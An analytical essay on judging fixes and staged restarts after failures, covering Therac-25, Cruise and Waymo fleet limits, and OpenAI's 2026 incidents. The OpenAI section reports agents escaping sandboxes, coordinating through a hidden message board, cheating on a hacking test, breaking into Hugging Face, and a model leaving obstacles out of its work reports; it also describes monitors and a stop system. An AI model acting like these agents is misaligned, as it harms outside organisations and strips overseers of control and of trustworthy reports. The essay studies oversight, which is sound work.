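Suppose that a system fails ten times in 10,000 runs. Fault A causes six of the failures and fault B causes three, while the developer decides to leave the cause of the tenth alone. Engineers judge that d is 0.9 for the fix to A and 0.6 for the fix to B. New faults are still appearing at a rate of one per 10,000 runs. The projected number of failures per 10,000 runs is

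1 + (0.1 × 6) + (0.4 × 3) + (0.75 × 1) = 3.55

The fixes should therefore remove about 65% of the failures. If both were perfect, the projection would be 2, and if both had a d of 0.5, it would be 6. The projection depends heavily on d, which engineers often have to estimate from judgement or experience with similar fixes. AECL in effect claimed a d of at least 0.99999, but d would have been 0 if it had blamed the wrong component.

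Crow's model also assumes that testing resembles normal use, that each fault has a constant failure rate, and that the developer makes the fixes at the end of the test. Because d normally lies between 0 and 1, the model leaves out fixes that make things worse. The 2002 repair at Quad Cities would have been hard to model this way, because it held while other parts cracked.

If engineers can reproduce a failure, they can measure d directly. Suppose that a dangerous combination of inputs occurs in one run in 10,000, and that the old software always fails when it does. By the rule of three, 30 clean tests of that combination show that the fixed software fails on it at most 10% of the time. Showing the same tenfold improvement in ordinary use would take 300,000 clean runs. Hager's work at Tyler was valuable partly because it let engineers trigger the fault at will and check whether a change had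 removed it.

A targeted test of a fix covers only the path to failure that people have already found. In January 1987, the Therac-25 in Yakima overdosed another patient because of a different software error from the one already found. The test is also informative only if the system behaves the same way in testing as in use, and AI models that recognise tests may not. Engineers therefore still need to run the system in ordinary use to look for unknown faults.

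### Raising a cap in stages

Operators often start small and expand if nothing goes wrong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, give this practice a mathematical basis. They developed it for driverless cars, which would need to cover an impractical number of miles to prove their safety through driving evidence alone. The aim is to keep the risk acceptable at each stage while safe operation provides evidence for moving to the next. According to *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026), the method calculates a cautious lower bound on the chance of avoiding failure over a limited future period.

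A simplified version shows how this works. Suppose that, before restarting a system, engineers have some justified confidence c that the fix left no dangerous fault. If they are wrong, the system has an unknown failure rate λ per run. After n clean runs, the chance that the next m runs will also be clean is

(c + (1 − c) × e<sup>−λ(n + m)</sup>) / (c + (1 − c) × e<sup>−λn</sup>)

Nobody knows λ, so the cautious choice is the value that makes this chance as low as possible. A very high λ would probably have caused a failure already, and a very low one is unlikely to cause a failure soon. The worst case lies between them, and it gives these minimum chances:

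| Initial confidence in the fix | Next stage one tenth as long as the clean record | Next stage as long as the clean record |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97.4% | 82.8% |
| 90% | 99.6% | 97.4% |
| 99% | 99.96% | 99.7% |

The minimum chance of completing the next stage without failure depends on the stage's length relative to the clean record, so an operator can make each stage longer than the last without raising the upper limit on its risk. With 90% initial confidence, a system that has completed 1,000 clean runs has at least a 97.4% chance of completing the next 1,000 without failure. After 100,000 clean runs, the same minimum applies to the next 100,000.

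The forecast depends heavily on c, the initial confidence in the fix. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, an observer with no such confidence would give the system only a 50% chance of running without failure for as long again as it already has. Engineers therefore need evidence for the fix before the first stage, such as a reproduced failure or a well-understood cause. If they merely assume a high value of c, the forecast will be reassuring because of that assumption.

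This simplified calculation also assumes that every stage involves the same kind of operation. That may be reasonable if the operator adds more cars on the same roads or more patients with the same treatment. The assumption fails when the next stage brings higher speeds, harder tasks or new users who behave differently, because λ may change. A new software version raises the same problem. The 2026 paper describes methods that carry over evidence from before a change, but one of these assumes that the change was an improvement, which is often in dispute after a failed fix.

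### Relying less on the fix

Designers can also reduce how much depends on the software. Littlewood and Strigini report that guidelines for Britain's nuclear industry did not allow the assumption that safety-critical software would fail on fewer than one in 10,000 demands. Any further protection a plant needed had to come from something else, such as a separate safety system.

The Therac-20 contained the same software error as the Therac-25 in Tyler, Texas, and students at the University of Chicago kept triggering it while they learned to use the controls. The error blew fuses and tripped breakers but didn't hurt anyone, because separate protective circuits kept the beam from turning on.

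Suppose a similar interlock stops 99 out of 100 overdoses. The software can then fail 100 times as often for the same risk to patients, so engineers need only one hundredth as many clean runs to show that it is good enough. They can test the interlock by deliberately putting the turntable in the wrong position with no patient in the room. By the rule of three, 300 tests without a failure would support the 99% figure, provided whatever makes the software fail does not also disable the interlock.

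In February 1987 the FDA and Canada's health authorities had the manufacturer, AECL, tell hospitals to stop using the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine for routine treatment. The restriction lasted until August, by which time AECL had submitted the fifth revision of its plan to correct the machine. This time the changes included hardware safeguards against software errors.

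## Driverless cars: Cruise's halved fleet and Waymo's school-bus fault

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, and Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, built driverless taxi services. In August 2023 California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for such cars, had Cruise halve its San Francisco fleet after a collision with a fire engine. Six weeks later, one of Cruise's cars dragged a pedestrian along the street. In autumn 2025 Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past stopped school buses in Austin, Texas. Waymo updated the software, but the violations continued, and the company refused the school district's request to keep its cars off the road while buses were picking up and dropping off children.

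### Fifty cars by day and 150 by night

At about 10 pm on 17 August 2023, an emergency vehicle answering a call hit a Cruise car that had entered an intersection on a green light, according to KQED's *Cruise Robotaxi Fleet Will Be Halved After 2 Crashes in San Francisco*. The collision injured the robotaxi's passenger (Hull, 2023). The DMV asked Cruise to halve its active fleet immediately, and Cruise agreed to run no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 at night.

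The limit would last until the DMV finished investigating and Cruise took "appropriate corrective actions to improve road safety", according to Fox Business' *California DMV requests Cruise to halve driverless car fleet after collision*. That condition did not specify how safe the cars had to become. Carscoops reported that the DMV also reserved the right to suspend or revoke Cruise's permits if it found an unreasonable risk.

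Halving Cruise's fleet reduced the expected number of crashes but not the risk per mile. The cap also allowed three times as many cars at night as by day, although the collision with the fire engine had happened at night. A human safety driver in each car would have reduced the risk per mile, because the driver could have braked.

Still, unlike more precise limits, a fleet cap reduces exposure to every fault in the cars, including those nobody has found yet. Cruise's cars had a serious fault of that kind.

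### The video of 2 October

On 2 October 2023 a human-driven car struck a woman in San Francisco and threw her in front of a Cruise car, which braked hard but ran over her before stopping. The software then misclassified the crash as a side impact and started to pull over with the woman still underneath, according to Fortune (2024). Transport Topics reported that the car dragged her 20 feet at up to 7 mph. She was severely injured.

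This failure had little in common with the August collision. Investigators studying how Cruise's cars dealt with fire engines would have had no particular reason to examine how the software responded to a person trapped under the car. The cap had roughly halved the weekly chance of such an encounter but did not prevent this one.

Cruise met California DMV officials the next day. The DMV said it learned of the dragging only later, from another government agency, and received the rest of the video on 13 October. Cruise replied that it had shown the DMV the complete video several times, but the California Highway Patrol supported the DMV's account, according to CalMatters (2023). The law firm Quinn Emanuel later investigated for Cruise, interviewing 88 employees and contractors. It found that Cruise had played, or tried to play, a 45-second video that included the dragging, but that nobody from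 the company had pointed it out aloud. The evidence did not establish that Cruise intended to deceive regulators, according to Cruise's summary of the findings.

On 24 October the California DMV suspended Cruise's permits to carry passengers and to test cars without a driver, with no end date (*DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023). One legal ground was that Cruise had misrepresented safety information, and the DMV argued that what Cruise left out made it harder to judge promptly whether the cars were safe. A regulator that has capped a fleet relies heavily on the company's own reports to decide when to lift the cap, so an incomplete report can undermine it.

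In November 2023 Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how the software responded after a collision. It returned to the road in stages in 2024, starting in Phoenix, Arizona. People drove the cars at first, and then the software drove under human supervision. Supervision made each mile safer but limited what Cruise could learn about the fix, since a supervisor would normally take over after a crash. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business, citing the time and money needed to expand it. Cruise had not resumed driverless service by then.

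### How Waymo's cars came to pass school buses

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus flashing its red lights and to stay stopped until the signals end. Waymo's software already did this, and had features to keep the car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on, according to Waymo's account in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency that oversees vehicle recalls.

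Most of the fleet received the release in mid-September. Waymo's monitoring picked up the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then went past it. Engineers identified the cause in October, and on 30 October an internal committee approved an urgent fix, which reached all the cars between 5 and 17 November.

Waymo's chronology lists no limit on driving during those eight weeks. The company might have removed the fault sooner by going back to the previous release, but that would also have undone any improvements in the new one.

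On 10 December, Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. It owned all of them and had already updated their software, so the recall required no further work on the cars.

### Counting violations before and after the update

On 20 November the Austin Independent School District wrote to Waymo that Waymo's cars had illegally passed the district's buses 19 times since the school year began, or about 1.5 times a week. In one case a student was still in the road. Five violations came after Waymo said in a letter on 5 November that software updates were in place, according to Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025). Those five are weak evidence that the fix failed, because the update didn't reach every car until 17 November and some of the cars involved may have been running the old software.

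The later violations are stronger evidence. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* reports three in December and another on 12 January, and the district reported one more on 14 January. At the old rate of 1.5 a week, Austin would have recorded about ten between 17 November and 23 January, excluding three weeks of holidays. The actual total of five suggests some improvement, but if the rate had not changed, there would still be about a 7% chance of seeing five or fewer.

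The 12 January case had a different cause. The Waymo car stopped for the bus and asked a remote human assistant, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five human-driven vehicles passed the same bus, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The November update was meant to stop cars from moving off to avoid blocking a bus, but this car moved only after the assistant gave it the wrong answer. As with the Therac-25, fixing one cause of a failure had left another in place.

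The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which recommends safety measures but does not regulate carmakers, opened an investigation on 23 January 2026. By then the Austin district had documented 23 violations, according to Education Week (2026). In March the NTSB was still trying to determine the probable cause.

NHTSA had been investigating since October 2025. In November 2026 it opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall has worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. It said most of the incidents it had identified came after Waymo finished installing the update, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). So the update did not end the problem, but the rate of incidents may still have fallen. The faulty release had been in wide use for only about two months before the update, which left much more time for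 incidents to occur afterwards.

Waymo says it has received no citations for this behaviour since March 2026, a period of roughly 20 school weeks by early November. If Austin had none in that time, the rule of three puts the rate there below about 0.15 a week, a tenth of what it had been. This would be good evidence of a real improvement if police cited every violation and Waymo's cars drove as much as before, but neither is certain. The first known violation led to no citation, and CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026) reports that Waymo paused its Texas service in May 2026 because its cars were entering flooded streets. A clean record also wouldn't show whether the November update or some later change had caused the improvement.

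### The cap that Waymo declined

The Austin district had asked for Waymo's cars to stay off the road only from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon, until the company could guarantee that they would obey the law. Over five school days, that comes to about 41 hours, or 24% of the week. The share of rides lost would probably have been higher, because those hours include the commute.

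Unlike Cruise's cap, keeping Waymo's cars off the road while school buses were loading would have removed the miles that contained the hazard. The risk of passing a loading bus would have fallen almost to zero per remaining mile, but the restriction would have done nothing about other faults, such as driving into floodwater.

The district's police chief said in WSMV's *Self-driving Waymo vehicles repeatedly passed stopped school buses, officials say* (2025) that Waymo "respectfully declined to stop operating" because it disagreed with the district's assessment of the risk. NHTSA also asked the company, in an email from Topka (2025), *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, whether it had stopped driving at those times or planned to. Waymo argued that the updated cars handled school buses better than human drivers do, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*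 (2025).

Human drivers set a low standard. The district records a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year, School Transportation News reported, so Waymo's 23 violations in about half a school year were around 0.7% of the total for that period. Waymo's cars matched human drivers only if they also made up about 0.7% of the vehicles that met a stopped school bus in the district. Without their actual share, the totals cannot support or refute Waymo's claim.

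If Waymo was right that its cars are safer than human drivers, they may belong on the road in general, but that doesn't settle whether they should drive near school buses before anyone has shown that a known fault is gone. The district had to weigh the danger to children against a temporary loss of taxi rides, and it could not force Waymo to accept its judgment.

The cap would also have delayed evidence of whether the fix worked in traffic, since the cars would have been parked while buses were loading. The district's demand for a guarantee might have kept the cap in place for a long time. Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in driverless-car safety, suggested milder measures in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*. He wrote that Waymo could have put safety drivers in the cars or used bus-tracking apps to avoid the buses. Safety drivers look like the better choice, because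 the software would still have encountered real school buses and someone in the car could have stopped it from passing them.

### How far 275 million miles goes

Waymo could point to a long driving record. *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research institute RAND, estimated that driverless cars would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher than the American rate of about 1.09 per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 mph, would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

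Measuring the death rate itself takes much longer. To estimate it to within 20% with the same confidence, the cars would need to drive about 8.8 billion miles if their true rate matched the human one. Driving that far would take the same 100 cars about 400 years.

Waymo passed 100 million miles in July 2025 and was adding about two million a week that autumn, according to NHTSA. At that pace, it would have reached roughly 235 million by early November 2026, and the true figure was probably higher because the fleet was growing. The estimate is close to the mileage required by RAND's easier test, which also requires that nobody dies, but is only about 3% of the mileage required by the harder one.

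Both estimates treat the fleet as one unchanging system, but Waymo keeps changing its software. A release in August 2025 introduced the school-bus fault, a month after the fleet passed 100 million miles, so none of those miles could have revealed it.

A total also combines easy driving with hard driving. Collisions involving Waymo's cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the fleet grew, but the number of crashes per million miles fell, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). A fleet's average crash rate can be low and falling even if its cars handle school buses badly, because they encounter school buses on only a small part of their mileage.

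### California's graded powers

In 2023 the California DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet, under threat of suspension. In April 2026 California adopted rules that explicitly let the DMV limit a company's fleet size, locations or speed, or the weather in which its cars may drive, when public safety requires it. *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (California DMV, 2026) describes these powers. Some of the rules took effect at once and others later. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, lists them as in force and dates the emergency-response provisions to 1 July.

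A smaller fleet only drives fewer miles, whereas a limit on location or weather can keep cars out of the conditions in which a known fault appears. A lower speed makes a collision less severe and gives the car more time to react, but it would not have stopped Waymo's cars from passing school buses, since one did so after slowing to 5 mph.

The rules also raise the standard for new services. Before a company can apply to deploy cars commercially, it must complete 50,000 miles of testing with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one, and prepare a safety case. Those 100,000 miles are less than a two-thousandth of RAND's 275 million. They can expose common faults, but most of the argument about rare ones has to come from the safety case, which the California DMV may consult outside experts to review.

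On 11 November 2026 California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state. Waymo had voluntarily paused freeway rides in May after cars drove into construction zones, then recalled about 3,800 vehicles in June and returned to freeways in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026). On 5 November three of its cars entered a closed section of US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day another tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (2026).

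The freeway ban targets the hazard much more closely than halving Cruise's fleet did. It keeps the cars away from freeway work zones, where they had repeatedly failed, but lets them carry passengers on other streets. Waymo extended the pause to its other cities, where the DMV has no authority.

The ban also lets the DMV decide when the fix is good enough. Waymo must now show the agency that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. The announced condition does not specify how many work zones the cars must handle correctly, or whether staged ones count.

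## OpenAI in 2026: a failed fix, two pauses and the return to training

Between July and October 2026, OpenAI three times restarted work that it had stopped after its AI models bypassed its security controls. The first restart followed a narrow fix that models bypassed within about a day, and it ended in a break-in at another company. Before the second, OpenAI halted some training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run for longer. OpenAI attached a limit to the third restart and now trains its most capable models without access to the live internet. Each time, OpenAI decided for itself that it was ready, whereas Waymo has to satisfy California's regulator before its cars can return to freeways.

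### Warnings in May and June

The failures involved *agents*, copies of a model that work through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser. During training and testing, OpenAI ran each agent in a *sandbox*, an isolated virtual computer. Many sandboxes had no internet access, and most agents were not allowed to communicate with each other. Agents still needed to install software, so OpenAI let them fetch it from a shared internal service.

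On 8 May an agent in a training run received a spreadsheet task that OpenAI had unintentionally made impossible, because it depended on files the agent could not reach. The agent tried and failed to reach the internet through the shared service, but it left a file in the service. Four days later another agent, stuck on a similar task, left a note there asking for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and added their own. By 26 May agents were reaching the internet through the service, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

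At about that time, a team at the company saw an agent using this improvised message board and saw some of the forbidden internet access, but the information did not reach the people who later needed it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that weaknesses in how the company escalated early warnings contributed to what followed.

Another warning came on 27 June, when a monitoring tool flagged unusual network activity. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. They also noticed that agents were using the shared service as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. Agents had gained administrator-level control of the service on 26 June, but OpenAI did not find evidence of this until 5 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw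 warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

### A repair that lasted about a day

Late on 4 July, heavy traffic from the agents knocked out the shared service. Responders investigated the next day, found that agents had taken control of it, and took it offline. Over two days they revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the route the agents had used and restricted what agents could request. They also rebuilt the service, which happened to wipe the message board. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

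By 8 July agents had set up a new message board and regained internet access, this time through weaknesses that the repair had not covered. The engineers had strengthened the part that failed without addressing what had caused it to fail. The same thing had happened at Quad Cities, where a thicker steel plate held but other parts of the steam dryer cracked.

Blocking one route did not remove the model's tendency to try to get around restrictions, which came partly from training. The model mainly responsible for the breach had trained while the first message board and the internet route were open. When OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs that produced this model, it found that serious forms of unauthorised communication had become more common as the run went on. Attempts to cheat by searching for hidden files or probing the test environment had also become more common, and training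 had reinforced them.

The leaders responsible for the July repair could not take this into account because they did not know about the message board or understand what the communication between agents meant. Colleagues had seen it in May, and responders had noted it in June. In two days the leaders could check that they had closed the known route, but they could hardly rule out others, so the company was in effect trusting that it had found the whole problem. Nobody outside OpenAI reviewed the evidence before the tests resumed.

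### Limits that OpenAI could have set in July

A cap might have contained the second failure, and OpenAI's findings suggest where to put it. ExploitGym had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the breach. Leaving them out for a few weeks would have removed much of what the agents were collaborating on, but also the part of the test most likely to reveal a jump in ability.

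OpenAI could also have limited how long agents worked on a problem. It found that agents using an extremely large amount of reasoning were the main cause of the incident. Some of them turned to riskier methods the longer they worked.

OpenAI also ran the tests without the instructions and surrounding software that it gives its models in products. When it later ran the same kind of test with them, the tendency to attack surrounding systems fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. OpenAI runs such tests with safeguards off to measure a model's full ability. But an instruction to stay within bounds should not stop a model from solving a task legitimately, so including one might have affected that measurement relatively little.

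Running fewer agents at once would probably have achieved less. It would have slowed the agents' exchange of notes and stolen credentials but not stopped it, because both stayed on the message board, where agents in later tests could find them.

### Tracing the breach

Between 10 and 13 July, while looking for answers to their test, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform where developers share AI models and data. They ran code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private collections of code. METR, a research institute that evaluates AI systems, found that about 700 agents took part in the attack and about 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

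Most of the agents had already obtained the right answer by cheating. They kept going because they had read online that the test also checks how a model finds the answer. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the rest of the attack could not have improved their scores.

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked the company whether OpenAI's data was affected. On 19 July an alert about activity on OpenAI's internal network led staff to the agents, and the staff began stopping the tests. On 20 July, twelve days after the agents regained internet access, the two companies compared stolen credentials and realised that they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI (2026) made its involvement public on 21 July.

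This time OpenAI stopped much more. It blocked ExploitGym completely and paused work in its research clusters in which frontier models could run code or use tools that could reach the internet. On 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all work with the family of models behind the breach, but OpenAI later found another saved version in light use and shut it down on 29 July. Unlike a reactor, which has one control room, a model can have copies running in many places, and an operator has to find them all before a limit is effective.

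OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, to study how the agents had behaved. Their analysis ran to 91 pages, compared with 37 for OpenAI's own report, but OpenAI had asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period begins on the day the tests resumed and leaves out the sighting in May, the decision in June to let the test continue, and the repair.

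OpenAI had another reason to pause work that month besides the breach. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, describes a model built for long-running tasks. A limited group of staff had been using the model, and it failed in new ways that the company's pre-release tests had not caught. OpenAI paused staff access and used the failures to design new tests.

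### Two weeks without reinforcement learning

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the Hugging Face breach and evidence about a forthcoming model called Astra as the two reasons for slowing down.

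On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's safety framework. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules.

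OpenAI made that pause because of a capability threshold, whereas it paused after the breach because of a failure. Astra had not attacked Hugging Face, although a different internal model from its family had regained administrator access to OpenAI's own systems on 19 July, using material that other agents had left behind. OpenAI therefore needed different evidence to resume in each case. After the breach, it needed evidence that models would no longer attack outside systems, or that it could stop them if they tried. For Astra, it needed evidence that its safeguards were strong enough for a more capable model, whether or not that model had ever misbehaved.

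The new requirements covered both. OpenAI put stronger isolation around any program that a model writes, and designed its network controls so that a break-in at one point would not by itself give access to the internet. It removed some shared services that might be vulnerable. Staff also attacked their own defences to look for weaknesses, a practice known as *red-teaming*.

The biggest change was in monitoring. Before the breach, OpenAI had monitored much of its training and its staff's use of coding agents, but not the tests in which the breach began. It now requires monitoring whenever a model uses tools in reinforcement learning or testing, if that model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, the released model that played a smaller part in the breach. For Astra, the rule covers all tool use. Simple detectors continuously check the model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious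 to more powerful automated investigators. These examine the model's actions and its *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before acting.

If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, OpenAI aims to page staff within 30 minutes. Staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

The new rule makes uncertainty a reason to stop a test. On 27 June, staff received a genuine alert but let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The estimate is plausible, but OpenAI made it after studying the breach, so it is weaker evidence of how well the monitoring would catch a different kind of failure.

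All this monitoring takes computing power. OpenAI estimates the overhead at roughly 20% of the *inference* compute being monitored, meaning the computing used to run models rather than to adjust them. If the total is fixed, the share left for running the models is

1 / (1 + 0.2) ≈ 83%

So monitoring is much like a derating of about one sixth, although the figure varies considerably between kinds of work. Unlike a pause, the reduction lasts as long as the monitoring does.

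### Restarting the largest run

While the largest run was on hold, OpenAI trained and tested models on a smaller scale to assess their behaviour, check its safeguards and gather more evidence that they would behave as intended. It restarted the run on 28 August and announced this four days later in *Path to Astra* (2026). It was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

Starting with smaller runs was a sensible way to limit the harm if the fix failed, but it was a weaker test of whether the fix worked. OpenAI had seen severe unauthorised communication increase over the course of a training run, so a short run could end before such behaviour became common enough to notice. Nobody has published a formula for how the hazard grows with the length or size of a run, so OpenAI could not extrapolate from small runs to larger ones the way CERN extrapolated from its measurements of copper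 joints.

Continued monitoring partly makes up for this, because it can catch the behaviour if it emerges later. OpenAI also said it was setting thresholds for intervening during training, with responses ranging from immediate containment to a correction before the next run. It did not publish the thresholds.

The public learned that the run had resumed after new safety and security requirements were in place. Like the closed action plan for Boston's Tufts Curve, the announcement reported that work was complete. It did not include results from the smaller runs. OpenAI published some encouraging test results for Astra itself, but the restarted run was meant to produce later versions.

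Two internal bodies at OpenAI could have examined the evidence. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior safety staff, assesses safeguards and advises the company's leaders. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the company's practices. Both had a role in reviewing the response to the breach, according to the technical report, but OpenAI did not say in its announcement who approved the restart. Outsiders had to trust that the smaller runs were a fair test and that OpenAI had judged the results strictly.

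### The escape of 20 September

Twenty-three days after the large run restarted, a research model in training that was supposed to have no internet access exploited a configuration error and reached a chatbot outside OpenAI. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models and said it had contained the incident.

NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the escape to 2 September, but The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* gives 20 September. The later date fits OpenAI's statement that it resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began.

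The accounts also disagree about the cause of the pause. OpenAI announced it a few hours after disclosing that it was investigating several incidents from the summer in which its agents behaved unexpectedly on US government websites. In one, agents found digital keys that gave access to data at the Department of Education, but they collected only public information. Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene*, a Norwegian news agency report, presents these incidents as the reason for the pause, as does the headline of KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. OpenAI's later account points to the September escape. The summer incidents may have added to the pressure to pause, but they happened before OpenAI had put all its new controls in place, so they are weaker evidence than the escape about whether those controls worked.

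The escape is stronger but mixed evidence. OpenAI had hardened and red-teamed its research systems during the summer pause, yet a configuration error either survived that work or appeared after it. The new monitoring did detect the escape, according to the company's account in The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. In July, by contrast, agents had been active for eleven days before an alert led staff to them. The fix did not contain the model, but it seems to have made the failure much smaller.

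OpenAI said it would not resume training until it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place. This was only loosely a release criterion, because nobody outside the company could tell when it had been met. OpenAI also said it expected to need more pauses as the technology developed.

### Back to training without the live internet

OpenAI set teams of its own agents to attack its research systems. It had cut many of the connections through which models might reach the internet after July, but had kept some to services for logging, measurement and checking users' identities. The agents found weaknesses in almost all of these services, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. They also escaped from sandboxes and found a hidden way to pass information between environments meant to be isolated. OpenAI says it patched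 the software, tightened its network restrictions and told the makers of the affected products.

OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October. The public learned this on 23 October from a company blog post about the tests, quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI said the tests had revealed no easy way for agents to get online without its monitors detecting it.

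That assurance is limited because it allows for routes that take skill to exploit, and agents had shown plenty of skill in July. It also allows for routes that monitors would notice, in which case safety depends on how fast staff can respond. Still, finding and repairing many weaknesses provides better evidence than engineers had in July, when they closed one route and restarted two days after the investigation began.

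The day before the post, METR and Redwood said that they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, according to NDTV.

This restart also brought a lasting restriction, with OpenAI's frontier models now training without live internet access. They practise browsing on stored copies of web pages, and only authorised agents may communicate with each other. The company says live access isn't necessary for training or most testing, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*.

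The cap fits the hazard well, because the main harm so far has come from agents reaching other organisations' systems. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents. A smaller training run would have made such contact less frequent, whereas a run with no outside connection should prevent it. But OpenAI had also meant to deny internet access to the agents that escaped in July and September, and the systems enforcing that rule had flaws. The new cap is an improvement to the extent that OpenAI has removed connections and added independent barriers, which would achieve much more than extending the old rule to more runs.

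Training offline also leaves OpenAI with less evidence of how its models behave online, although it builds many of them to browse the live web and use apps for customers. A model that behaves well on stored pages may behave differently on real websites, which change, respond and sometimes contain instructions from strangers. OpenAI will keep the cap until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but Engadget noted that it did not say what those safeguards would be.

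By early December, the restarted training was about nine weeks old. Even if no model has escaped in that time, an observer with no other evidence would, by Littlewood and Strigini's formula, put the chance of another nine weeks without an escape at only 50%. OpenAI has other evidence, including the repairs and the attacks on its own systems, so its estimate could reasonably be higher. Outsiders have less reason for confidence because they hear about problems late. The October post appeared 22 days after training resumed.

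OpenAI has since made it easier to stop a model. In November The Insider reported that a central system called Control Room could halt any research task within 35 seconds of a decision. The software that runs a model has to get permission from Control Room before it produces any output, and every task that uses agents needs an approved safety justification. If Control Room breaks down, all requests fail until it works again. These rules already covered research on frontier models, and OpenAI was extending them to the rest. The system would have been useful in July, when staff needed more than a week to find the last running copy of the model family behind the breach. Control Room shortens the time between a decision and a stop, but people or monitors still have to notice the problem and decide it is serious.

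### Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra

During the September pause, OpenAI also withheld a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. On 28 September it confirmed that it would not release the model, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

The company gave two reasons, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026): the model was not as good as the company wanted at staying within what a user had authorised, or at telling the user what kind of work it had done. The first problem is a mild form of what went wrong in July, when agents went far beyond their assigned task. The second makes such behaviour harder to notice, because a user who gets an incomplete report may not know that anything needs correcting.

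Withholding the model capped its release, which protected customers and anyone whose systems the model might have reached while acting for them. It could not protect OpenAI's own network or outsiders from what the model did during training, when both the July and September failures began. Withholding the model was also simpler than pausing training, because customers could keep using an earlier version of Astra.

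Seven weeks later, on 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead. The published evidence does not clearly show that the new version fixed the old one's problems. OpenAI's safety document says that it performed about as well as the original GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether it behaves as intended, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. The newsletter writer thezvi quotes these findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* and argues that similar scores amount to a setback, because more capable models pose a harder challenge.

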